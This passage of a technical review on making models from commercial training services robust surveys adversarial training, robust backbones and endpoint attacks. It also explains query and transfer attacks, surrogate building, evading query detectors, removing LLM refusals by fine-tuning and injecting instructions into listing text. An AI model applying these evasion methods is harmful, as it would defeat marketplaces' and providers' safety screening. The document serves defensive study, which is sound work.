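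Repairing a model after fine-tuning looks more promising. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless examples, then used safety examples to return the rate of harmful answers to zero. They used 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one lost 10.6 points on a reading test. A model that refused everything would also give no harmful answers, so a customer who tries this should check that the model still answers ordinary questions.

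Re-testing can keep an unsafe model from going online, though it does not make the model safer. Each new version needs its own test. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26, between fine-tunes that differed only in their random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines the same problem with 150 fine-tuned checkpoints.

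The provider's own test can also be inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model failed the safety check despite being trained with the same data, seed and settings as one that had passed. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations too. However, it scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026 and recommends Promptfoo, another testing tool, as a replacement.

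Some customers may deliberately fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an automated auditor meant to catch them by inspecting the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one.

### Language models fine-tuned as classifiers

The marketplace could also fine-tune a language model to sort written listings into categories. OpenAI names classification among the main uses of its service and suggests measuring accuracy against reference answers. The failure in this task is a wrong label, which a seller might cause by rewording a listing for a knife until the model labels it a toy, while buyers still understand what is for sale.

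The providers' safety checks would not catch this, because they look for harmful content and the word "toy" contains none. Studies of refusal don't measure robustness to rewording either. Of the datasets that Cao and colleagues used, the medical exam questions are the closest to a classification task. These questions left refusals intact, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether rewording a question could change the model's answer. Adding refusals to the training data also would not teach a model to label reworded listings correctly.

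As with tables, a fair test counts only valid changes. A human reader usually has to confirm that a reworded listing still describes a knife, because if it now describes a toy, the model's answer should change.

Language models also have a weakness that the linear models and tree ensembles lack. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services* that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. A listing can therefore contain an instruction to the model, which the model may follow instead of classifying the listing. The marketplace would not detect this weakness by measuring accuracy on honest sellers' listings.

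## Training for robustness when the provider controls the training

Adversarial training is the best-established way to make an image classifier resist small changes to its input, but on an automatic service only the provider can apply it.

### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters w that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even when an attacker alters every image in the most damaging way the perturbation budget allows:

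minimise over w the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; w) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside them is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers this way with ε = 8/255. One training step went as follows:

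1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images with their labels.
2. Add a random change within the budget to each image.
3. Make each change more damaging with ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255, while the model's parameters stay fixed.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then move on to a new batch and attack the updated model.

For the last step they used a loss called TRADES, which has one term for accuracy and another for stability:

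loss = L(x, y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p(x) and p(x′) are the model's class probabilities for the original and altered image, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. β, set to 5 in the paper, controls the balance between the two terms.

### The cost in computing, data and accuracy

Most of the extra computing in adversarial training goes into the attack. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Fine-tuning takes less computing than training from scratch, but the attack adds a similar burden. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned Swin, an image model, on Caltech256, a collection of photographs of 256 kinds of object. On one graphics processor, full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours without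 attacks and 13.5 hours with a seven-step attack, about six times as long. Training only the last layer took 0.71 hours without attacks and 11.98 hours with them, about 17 times as long, because the attack has to compute gradients through the whole network even when most of it is frozen.

Adversarial training also needs far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their most robust model on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs and 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A platform's customer may have only 50 photographs per label.

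Finally, robust models make more mistakes on ordinary images. The table shows how much accuracy on these images robust models lose on average in *VanillaBench*, counting only models with an exact non-robust counterpart. It also shows the best scores on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of white-box and black-box attacks. The RobustBench scores are as of July 2026, when the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

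| Benchmark | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Max norm, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | Max norm, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

If accuracy fell by 8.5 points, the marketplace would misfile about one more photograph in every twelve, from honest sellers as well as hostile ones. The ImageNet figure may be too low, because the ordinary networks in that comparison used older training recipes than the best now available.

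### What scaling studies say about the limits

To find out whether more computing would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The researchers estimated the other values from their results, and this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

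Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark itself, because an attack budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the correct answer on such small images. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best model. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5 per cent. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Excluding these raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent.

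The 90 per cent ceiling is an uncertain extrapolation from one dataset, one family of networks and the training methods of 2024. The current CIFAR-10 leader scores 1.6 points higher than the best model in the study that estimated the ceiling. It uses a network of the same design and size, but modifies it after training. Better methods can therefore still raise scores without more scale, but a provider cannot expect to make a customer's model fully robust just by spending more on training.

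### Why uploading adversarial examples is different

A customer of an automatic service can make adversarial examples with a surrogate model, add them to the upload with their correct labels, and have the service retrain the model. Papernot and colleagues tried this on Google's service, and a new attack still fooled the retrained model.

A variation on the mugs and bowls shows how this can fail. Suppose the 10,000 faint values form two halves of 5,000, and the first model adds up only the first half. Its total averages 2,525 for mugs and 2,475 for bowls, so the model is right 99.98 per cent of the time. The customer attacks it with ε = 0.01 and uploads the altered photographs. The attack makes the first half of the values point to the wrong answer but leaves the second half unchanged, because the first model did not use it. The service can then reach 99.98 per cent accuracy on the original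 and altered photographs with a model that adds up only the second half. A new attack on the second half, with the same ε, shifts that model's total by 50 and reverses almost every answer.

With adversarial training, the attack would move to the second half as soon as the model began to rely on it. Neither half would then be reliable, so the model would have to use the coded card.

Training on altered copies is more useful against changes that do not depend on the model, such as rotation and noise. In *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020) trained with randomly rotated, cropped, flipped and greyscale images. They also filtered incoming images, and they do not separate the effect of the filters from that of training. With both in place, the share of attacks that failed rose from 70 to 80 per cent for rotation, from 60 to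 80 per cent for one kind of noise and from 50 to 95 per cent for another. Still, a marketplace could add rotated and cropped copies of its photographs on almost any service, and these resemble what a seller without technical skills would try.

### Robust backbones

A provider could instead start every customer's model from an adversarially trained backbone. Suppose no change within the budget can move the backbone's features by more than c, measured by the Euclidean norm. If the service trains only the last layer, with weights u and v for two classes, an attacker can change the margin between their scores by at most

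‖u − v‖₂ · c

The bound applies to any task, so one expensive round of training could help thousands of customers. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, also found a close theoretical link between the stability of a network's features and the robustness of models built on them. They used this link to improve robustness with almost no changes or access to the original network's weights.

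How much of this robustness remains depends on the fine-tuning. According to Zhao and Bagchi, ordinary fine-tuning of a robust backbone can preserve some robustness, but a high level still requires adversarial training on the customer's data. A network trained from scratch against a one-step attack often loses nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks, but they found that fine-tuning a robust backbone against a one-step attack avoided this problem at the usual perturbation sizes. One-step fine-tuning took a quarter as long as the seven-step version and reduced robust accuracy by an average of 0.4 points at ε = 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255.

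Which layers were trained mattered more. On Caltech256 with ε = 8/255, full fine-tuning with the one-step attack gave 77.9 per cent ordinary accuracy and 50.1 per cent robust accuracy. Freezing the backbone and training small added layers raised these to 86.9 and 56.9 per cent. So freezing a robust backbone can be an advantage, even though freezing an ordinary one helps attackers.

Even an ordinary backbone can lose robustness during fine-tuning. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked robustness while fine-tuning an ordinary image model on Caltech256 in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. Robust accuracy rose to about 25 per cent after 400 training steps, then fell to about 10 per cent, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90 per cent within 1,000 steps. A service that stops training when ordinary accuracy peaks would miss the more robust version. The perturbation budget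 was only 1/255, so stopping early is no substitute for adversarial training.

Goodman and colleagues recommended robust ImageNet backbones as best practice in 2020, but Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues wrote in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) that nearly all widely used public backbones were still not robust. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* aims to produce one hardened network that would suit a provider well because it stays robust across many tasks, with no loss of ordinary accuracy and no hardening for each new task.

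### Adversarial fine-tuning as a setting

A provider could also keep its ordinary backbones and let customers switch on adversarial training during fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Several earlier teams considered a robust backbone essential, but Ngnawé and colleagues found that the usual method fails largely because it uses full-strength attacks from the start, so the model spends much of its training without learning the customer's task. At ε = 4/255, validation accuracy on aircraft photographs stayed below 5 per cent for the first 30 epochs.

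Their remedy is to begin with ordinary fine-tuning and then raise the budget gradually to its target. These are some of their results at ε = 4/255, with ordinary accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

| Backbone | Task | Full budget throughout | Gradual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Aircraft | 6.4% / 2.8% | 58.6% / 13.2% |
| Swin | Aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% |
| Swin | Caltech objects | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% |
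| ResNet-50 | Dogs | 57.1% / 19.8% | 69.1% / 15.9% |

The gradual method rescued models that would otherwise have been useless, but on easier tasks it mainly improved ordinary accuracy and sometimes reduced robust accuracy. A provider could not safely offer a switch with a fixed budget, because a setting that works for one customer can ruin another's model.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) helps explain the disagreement about backbones. It compares 40 of them on six datasets, with two kinds of adversarial loss and three fine-tuning methods. Robust backbones were clearly best when fine-tuning was short or limited to the last layer. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, convolutional networks with ordinary pretraining on large datasets often did best. Only five of the 40 backbones were robust, so the comparison rests on a small sample. A low-cost automatic service is closer to the short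 or last-layer case, so it would probably gain more from a robust backbone.

### Renofeation

*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) addressed a narrower threat, in which the attacker uses only the public backbone. It gave Google's Cloud AutoML and Microsoft's Custom Vision as examples of services where this threat matters. One author worked at Microsoft, but the team ran all its experiments in the laboratory.

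Renofeation discards the backbone's weights but keeps its knowledge. The new model starts from random weights and learns from the customer's photographs, with a penalty for features that differ from the backbone's:

loss = L(x, y) + λ Σₗ ‖fₗ(x) − bₗ(x)‖₂²

Here fₗ and bₗ are the features of the new model and the backbone at layer l, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To keep the new model from copying the backbone too closely, the method randomly drops some features during training and averages the weights from many points late in training.

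The researchers attacked models for recognising dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. The attack drove the features of a public ResNet-18 backbone to extreme values. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| DELTA (fine-tuning with the same feature penalty) | 83.0% | 74.3% |
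| DELTA with adversarial training | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| Renofeation | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| Training from scratch | 67.9% | 5.5% |

The low success rate against Renofeation is impressive because the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost 13 times the usual 8/255. But this result does not show that Renofeation is better than adversarial training in general. Renofeation works by making the customer's model unlike the backbone, which gives no obvious protection against an attacker who has the model itself or builds a surrogate by querying the endpoint. Chin and colleagues tested neither kind of attacker, and their adversarial training was light, with three attack steps per image.

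Renofeation used at least three times as many training iterations as fine-tuning. Its average accuracy was 1.3 points below DELTA's with all the training photographs and 2.7 points below with a third of them. Customers with small datasets would therefore lose the most accuracy by using it, and they are also the most likely to get a model with a frozen backbone.

### Automatic hardening after training

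Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021), in *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*, built the closest thing to a hardening option for an automatic service. The IBM researchers used an automated search to design and train a network for each dataset, then applied adversarial training without manual tuning. They raised the perturbation budget in stages from 1/255 to 16/255, and within each stage increased the share of adversarial examples in each batch from zero to a half. Without these gradual increases, training often collapsed, much as Ngnawé and colleagues later found with fine-tuning.

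On CIFAR-10, the whole process took about two days. A search that tested candidates for robustness took about 14 days and reached the same robust accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy was ten percentage points higher. The table shows ordinary accuracy, followed by accuracy under projected gradient descent with ε = 8/255, for images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Task | Before hardening | After hardening |
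|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 95.0% / 0.0% | 93.3% / 87.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.9% / 40.8% | 99.5% / 68.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 0.0% | 82.9% / 46.4% |
| STL10 (objects) | 84.2% / 0.5% | 57.0% / 31.1% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 54.3% / 4.5% | 45.2% / 13.9% |
| 101 kinds of food | 42.5% / 0.8% | 29.8% / 6.2% |

The paper describes the loss of ordinary accuracy as insignificant, but it was 27 points on STL10. A provider that hardened every model automatically would leave some customers much worse off, so it would have to show customers both ordinary and robust accuracy and let them choose. AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracies than those reported.

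Rawat and colleagues also hardened nine text classifiers. On a spam dataset, hardening raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 86.4 per cent without reducing accuracy on unaltered messages. But the attack altered the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, which a person sending text cannot do directly, so the result is weak evidence that hardening would stop a seller from evading a classifier by rewording a listing.

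### What customers can use now

The Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI guides discussed earlier describe no setting for robustness to adversarial examples. The guides do not cover every product, so a major service may still offer one, and a provider could also harden a backbone without telling customers. A customer should therefore ask the provider directly.

Customers who cannot get a robust model from their provider can rent computing power and run adversarial training themselves. They could start from one of the more than 80 robust models that RobustBench offers for download. But this requires the expertise that automatic services are meant to make unnecessary. Customers who stay with an automatic service can add rotated, cropped or noisy copies of their images to the training data they upload, and for language models they can sometimes mix in safety examples.

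### Robustness to one kind of change

Any of these methods may leave a model vulnerable to changes unlike those used in training. For example, a Euclidean budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 127 steps if the rest stay the same, while a max-norm budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value, but by at most 8 steps each. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a model can pass a test under one and fail under the other. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between norms for ten robust CIFAR-10 models.

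In the example of the mugs and bowls, improving one kind of robustness can weaken another. Adversarial training with ε = 0.01 would favour model B, which uses only the coded card, over model A, which adds up the faint values. But if a seller covers the card on a mug with one for a bowl, a single value changes from about 0.75 to 0.25, and model B classifies the mug as a bowl. Model A still classifies it correctly because it does not use the card.

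## Attacks and defences once the model is online

Once a model is behind a prediction endpoint, attackers can test altered inputs on it directly and use its answers to improve the next attempt.

### What an endpoint reveals and what a query costs

An endpoint returns either a label alone or labels with confidence scores, and the provider usually charges for each query. In *CloudLeak* (2020), Yu, Yang and colleagues paid $1 to $3 per thousand queries to models they had trained on Microsoft's Custom Vision. A seller trying to list knives on a marketplace that screens photographs with such a model would not pay for queries, because the marketplace submits the photographs and pays for the predictions. But the seller may learn only whether each listing was accepted, and risks losing the account after too many rejections.

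Scores help an attacker much more than labels do. If a small change to a photograph lowers the score for "weapon" from 0.93 to 0.91, the label stays the same, but the attacker knows that the change helped.

### Estimating a gradient from paired queries

Let s(x) be the score that the endpoint returns for the correct label, which the attacker wants to lower. The attacker draws a random pattern u, with one number for each value in the photograph, and sends two copies. One has a small amount h of the pattern added, and the other has the same amount subtracted:

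slope along u ≈ [s(x + hu) − s(x − hu)] / 2h

If h is 0.01 and the two scores are 0.893 and 0.907, the slope is −0.7, so adding the pattern lowers the score. The attacker repeats this with n patterns and averages them, weighting each by its slope:

g ≈ (1/n) Σ slopeᵢ · uᵢ

The result g estimates the gradient, and the attacker can use it in place of the real one in projected gradient descent.

The estimate g is rough. For a photograph with d values, the cosine between g and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)), and a cosine of 1 would be a perfect match. With n = 50 pairs, it is about 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but only 0.02 for a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high. Attackers can still make progress by taking many such steps, but they need a lot of queries. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*,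 cite an early attack that succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time but took an average of 104,342 queries per image. At the prices above, that many queries would cost roughly $100 to $310 for one photograph.

An attacker with a surrogate model needs far fewer queries. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, used an attack called P-RGF, which uses the surrogate's gradient to guide its choice of random patterns. By the formula above, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.4 to the target's is as accurate as an estimate made from about 585 pairs of queries on a CIFAR-10 image, or nearly 29,000 on the larger photograph.

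### Surrogates trained in the same way as the target

The 2016 attacks on Amazon and Google showed that an attacker can build a useful surrogate from queries alone. Yu and colleagues did this with larger networks. They started from a public pretrained network, made images close to its decision boundaries, had the endpoint label them, and fine-tuned the network on those labels. The researchers had trained the target models below on commercial platforms as ordinary customers.

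| Target | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, Microsoft | 77.9% | 76.1% | 2,150 | $2.15 |
| Flowers, Microsoft | 90.7% | 88.1% | 2,550 | $7.65 |
| Flowers, Google AutoML Vision | 89.2% | 88.1% | 2,550 | Not given |
| Faces, IBM Watson | 84.9% | 83.7% | 3,320 | Not given |

Yu and colleagues measured the copies' accuracy, not how well adversarial examples transferred from them. Accuracy and transfer can differ, as they did for the 2016 surrogate built from hand-drawn digits.

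An attacker can also pay to train a model on the same public service that the target's owner used. A seller could collect photographs from the marketplace's listings, which already show each product's category, and upload them to the service. The resulting model would come from the same training code and probably have the same backbone. If the service allows export, the seller can then compute gradients on that model directly.

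Laboratory results suggest that such a surrogate would help an attacker a lot, but less than having the target itself. Hong and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Adversarial examples made on it did 66 per cent as much damage to the first model as examples made on that model itself.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found a larger gap with a model that Gmail uses to identify file types. Their attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time with full access to the model, but only 35 per cent of the time with a single surrogate that differed from it only in the randomness of its training. Attackers who trained many such surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them closed most of the gap. On a training service, each extra surrogate would require another training job.

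### Releasing a device version of a hosted model

Some customers put a small version of their model in a phone app and keep the full one online. Anyone who extracts the small model gets a surrogate made from the target itself.

Hong and colleagues measured the effect on 19 pairs of models, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They made the device versions in several ways. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer digits, pruning removes the least important connections, and distillation trains a small network to imitate the large one's outputs. They also trained compact networks from scratch on the same data. The attacks used ε = 8/255 and at most 4,000 queries per image. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, where the transfer column compares the damage with that of a white-box attack:

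| Attacker's surrogate | Transfer, relative to white-box | Average queries | Success of query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,047 | 28% |
| Separately trained ResNet-50 | 66% | 864 | 82% |
| Quantised version | 100% | 14 | 100% |
| Pruned version | 100% | 15 | 100% |
| Distilled ResNet-18 | 70% | 752 | 85% |
| MobileNetV2, trained from scratch | 72% | 656 | 87% |
| SqueezeNet, trained from scratch | 45% | 1,508 | 67% |

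The researchers summarise the saving as 10 to 100 times fewer queries, but it was a factor of more than 200 for a quantised version and two for SqueezeNet. The averages appear to count every failure as 4,000 queries.

The fairest baseline is the separately trained ResNet-50, because an attacker could train one without the customer's help. Compared with this baseline, releasing a quantised or pruned version of the model was very harmful, but releasing a compact network trained from scratch made little or no difference. This is because quantising a model barely changes its gradients, while a new network learns different ones.

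Hong and colleagues then tested the attacks on two commercial services. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced device models that were functionally identical to the hosted ones apart from quantisation and software optimisation. Both kinds of attack succeeded almost every time, with fewer than 20 queries.

On Google's AutoML Vision, the effect was weak. One-step adversarial examples made using the device model did 14 per cent as much damage as the white-box standard, compared with 3 to 5 per cent for examples made on unrelated networks. With ten-step examples, the device model was no better than the unrelated networks. The query attack succeeded on 20 per cent of images with the device model and 23 per cent without a surrogate.

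This does not show that Google's device models were safe to release. The researchers had to approximate gradients because the file format did not let them compute them, and a more determined attacker might reconstruct the model exactly. They also blame the endpoint's restriction to whole-number pixel values, which removes very small changes. Rounding could well disrupt a query attack, which relies on tiny changes to probe the model, but it is a less convincing explanation for the transfer results, because it moves a pixel value by at most half a step and the attack could move it by eight.

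### Making the device version less similar

Hong and colleagues propose a defence called similarity-unpairing, which fine-tunes the device model to keep its accuracy while making its gradients differ from the hosted model's:

loss = L(x, y) + λ · cos(gradient of device model, gradient of hosted model)

Both gradients are with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hosted model does not change. In a first test on a full-sized copy of the CIFAR-10 model, the defence reduced the query attack's success rate from 100 to 15 per cent and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The results were weaker for models small enough to run on a device. The table gives the best result for each, before and after the defence.

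| Device version | Accuracy | Transfer, relative to white-box | Average queries | Success of query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised, CIFAR-10 | 91% → 91% | 100% → 31% | 14 → 1,132 | 100% → 74% |
| Pruned, CIFAR-10 | 88% → 91% | 100% → 46% | 20 → 881 | 100% → 81% |
| Distilled ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88% → 84% | 70% → 37% | 752 → 2,337 | 85% → 43% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93% → 92% | 76% → 35% | 580 → 1,173 | 89% → 75% |
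| Quantised, ImageNet | 76% → 73% | 100% → 91% | 13 → 240 | 100% → 97% |
| Pruned, ImageNet | 73% → 73% | 100% → 94% | 12 → 148 | 100% → 99% |

On CIFAR-10, the defended quantised model was no more useful to an attacker than a separately trained ResNet-50. On ImageNet, whose photographs are much more like a marketplace's, it was still considerably more useful than a separately trained network, which needed about 650 queries per image and succeeded 87 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning or a higher learning rate would help.

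An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it further. Nasr and colleagues trained additional surrogates with the same unpairing penalty, attacked them all together, and found that the attack succeeded more often as they added surrogates.

Nasr and colleagues therefore built a different defence for Gmail, which scrambles the input with a secret key before the model receives it. The public and private versions of the model use different keys, so a change that fools one rarely fools the other. Google has put this defence into production. It does not stop an attacker who queries the private model directly. Stronger scrambling also reduced accuracy, and they are unsure whether the method would work on harder tasks. It seems a poor fit for automatic image services, because pretraining a backbone on ordinary photographs would help little with scrambled ones.

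Adversarial training of the hosted model gives some protection even if the device version is nearly identical. In tests by Hong and colleagues, the query attack succeeded against adversarially trained models 53 to 64 per cent of the time and took 1,476 to 1,886 queries, but these models were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate.

The simplest precaution for most customers is to avoid exporting a compressed copy of a model that also runs online. Customers who need both can train the device version separately with a different design, although that version may be less accurate.

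### Tests on the providers' ready-made models

Several teams have attacked the general image-labelling services that providers train themselves, so these results are not measurements of customers' own models.

Goodman and Wei altered 100 photographs of cats by adding noise, rotating them or keeping only one colour channel, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning. With suitable settings, noise made Google's, Microsoft's and Clarifai's services fail almost every time, and Amazon's about half the time. The changes were plainly visible, and an attack counted as successful whenever the top label was not "cat". Microsoft's service had labelled only 58 of the 100 unaltered cats correctly, so its failure rate is weak evidence of the changes' effect.

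Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a much larger test with adversarial examples made on surrogates. They applied 180 combinations of network, training method and attack to the same 200 photographs of ten kinds of object. Across the ResNet surrogates, the average misclassification rate was 23.2 per cent on Google's service, 19.3 on Baidu's, 7.1 on Amazon's and 6.4 on Alibaba's. The researchers warn against ranking the platforms by these figures, which depend on the chosen classes and on how they matched each platform's labels to their own.

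Laboratory attacks usually do better than this, partly because the surrogate and target in many laboratory studies share training data and classes. A commercial service has far more training data, an unknown design and a much larger set of labels. It also returns several labels at once, and Mao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no correct label remained above a confidence threshold. An attack that replaces "knife" with "toy" as the top label therefore fails if "knife" still scores above the threshold.

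Some advice from laboratory studies also failed on these services. Simpler surrogates were not reliably better, and no family of networks was always best. The one-step fast gradient sign method transferred better than projected gradient descent, perhaps because the latter's many small steps fit the attack too closely to the surrogate. The researchers also tried random patterns that changed every value by 0.1, or about 25 levels on a 0–255 scale, and kept the first one that fooled the surrogate. These patterns caused errors 16.5 to 39.1 per cent of the time, and on every platform they did so more often than the average attack. Some apparent transfer may therefore be sensitivity to any large disturbance.

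Newer attacks transfer much better. The method of Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, looks for changes that keep the surrogate's loss high over a whole neighbourhood, since these are less likely to depend on the exact position of its decision boundaries. Before each step, it computes gradients at 20 nearby points and averages them. It finds each point by moving a random distance in the direction of the previous gradient:

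xᵢ = x + |p| · sign(gᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the current image, p is random noise and gᵢ₋₁ is the gradient at the previous point. The table shows the percentage of images that four commercial labelling services classified correctly:

| Images | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.3% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 64.3% | 60.3% |
| Older transfer attack (NI-FGSM) | 40.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 49.8% | 35.7% |
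| Gradient-guided sampling | 15.7% | 13.9% | 10.9% | 21.7% | 15.6% |

Images made without any queries reduced the services' accuracy by about three quarters. The main experiments used ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget, and a smaller budget would probably reduce accuracy less. The same method lowered the average accuracy of five OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chat models from 79.2 to 47.5 per cent.

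A customer's model could be easier or harder to fool than these. It has fewer labels and less training data. An attacker may also know its backbone, which can make attacks far more effective. But the attacker may have to cause a particular error, such as getting a knife labelled "toy". Mao and colleagues found that the wrong label given by the surrogate model appeared in the service's answer only 3 to 10 per cent of the time.

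### Hiding the scores

The simplest safeguard is to return only the label. This stops an attacker from computing slopes as described above, but not from finding the decision boundary. In the label-only attack HopSkipJump, the attacker starts with a photograph that already gets the desired label and uses binary search to move it towards the original until it is just on the desired side of the boundary. The attacker then adds random patterns to this image, about half of which produce the desired label. By adding up the patterns that do and subtracting those that don't, the attacker estimates the direction that leads away from the boundary. A label carries less information than a score, so label-only attacks usually need many more queries.

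The 2016 attacks on Amazon and Google also used only labels, and an attack made entirely on a surrogate needs no answers from the target model. The marketplace should still hide scores from sellers, because doing so has no drawback. It can use the scores internally, for instance to send doubtful photographs to its staff.

### Transforming the input

A customer can also alter each photograph before the model receives it, to try to destroy the attacker's changes. Niu and colleagues tested seven such defences in the laboratory. Without any defence, their attack had an average success rate of 82.1 per cent on nine models. JPEG compression reduced this to 79.0 per cent and storing colours with fewer digits to 81.3 per cent, while random resizing and padding had no effect. The most effective defence, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with an image generator, which reduced the success rate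 to 42.1 per cent.

These figures favour the defender, because Niu and colleagues did not adapt their attack to each defence. An adaptive attacker would apply the same transformation to the surrogate's input while computing gradients. If the transformation is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions. If it has no useful gradient, as with compression, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation. Attackers who query the endpoint don't need to know about the transformation, because the endpoint's answers already include its effect.

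### Detecting related queries and limiting use

Query attacks can be detected because they often involve sending hundreds of slightly different versions of one photograph, which an honest user has little reason to do. Stateful detection stores past queries and flags an account when too many of its queries are close to each other. PRADA, which is designed to detect model copying, instead checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow the bell-shaped distribution typical of natural images.

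Yu and colleagues evaded PRADA by adjusting how far their images lay from the decision boundary. On the traffic-sign model, PRADA missed several versions of their attack completely when its threshold was lenient. With a stricter threshold, it caught all of them after 110 queries, long before the copy was finished. But strict thresholds can also flag honest users, and the false alarm rate reached 93 per cent in their tests.

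*An Adversarial Strategic Game for Machine Learning as a Service* (Sun, Alpcan and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens after detection. The researchers built a small training service, attacked it with HopSkipJump and banned the accounts they detected. Their detector used measurements that only the machines' operator can see, such as processor load, memory use and network traffic. Across five query patterns, it banned 6,152 accounts, compared with 1,020 for stateful detection.

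Most of that difference came from slow attacks. Stateful detection banned 754 accounts when the attacker sent queries at full speed but only 8 and 12 with the two slowest patterns, where Sun and colleagues' method banned 1,246 and 958. However, these counts cover a fixed period and do not directly measure how many accounts an attacker needs to fool the model once. The querying patterns also came from recorded attacks meant to overload websites, so people attacking a model might behave differently.

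The marketplace can store and compare sellers' photographs, even though it cannot observe its provider's processors. It would have to allow for several similar shots of the same product. It can also limit how many rejected listings a seller may resubmit, and require proof of identity for new accounts so that attackers find it harder to replace banned ones.

Attackers can try to evade detection by spreading queries over many accounts, or by cropping and rotating each copy of an image so that it no longer resembles the last. They may not need to if they have a good surrogate, because an attack that takes 14 queries gives a detector very little evidence, and a successful transfer attack may involve a single upload.

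### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the only safeguard here with a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of each photograph, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and has the model classify them all. The final answer is the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the model gives the top label with probability p under this noise, and p is above one half, no change with a Euclidean size below

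R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

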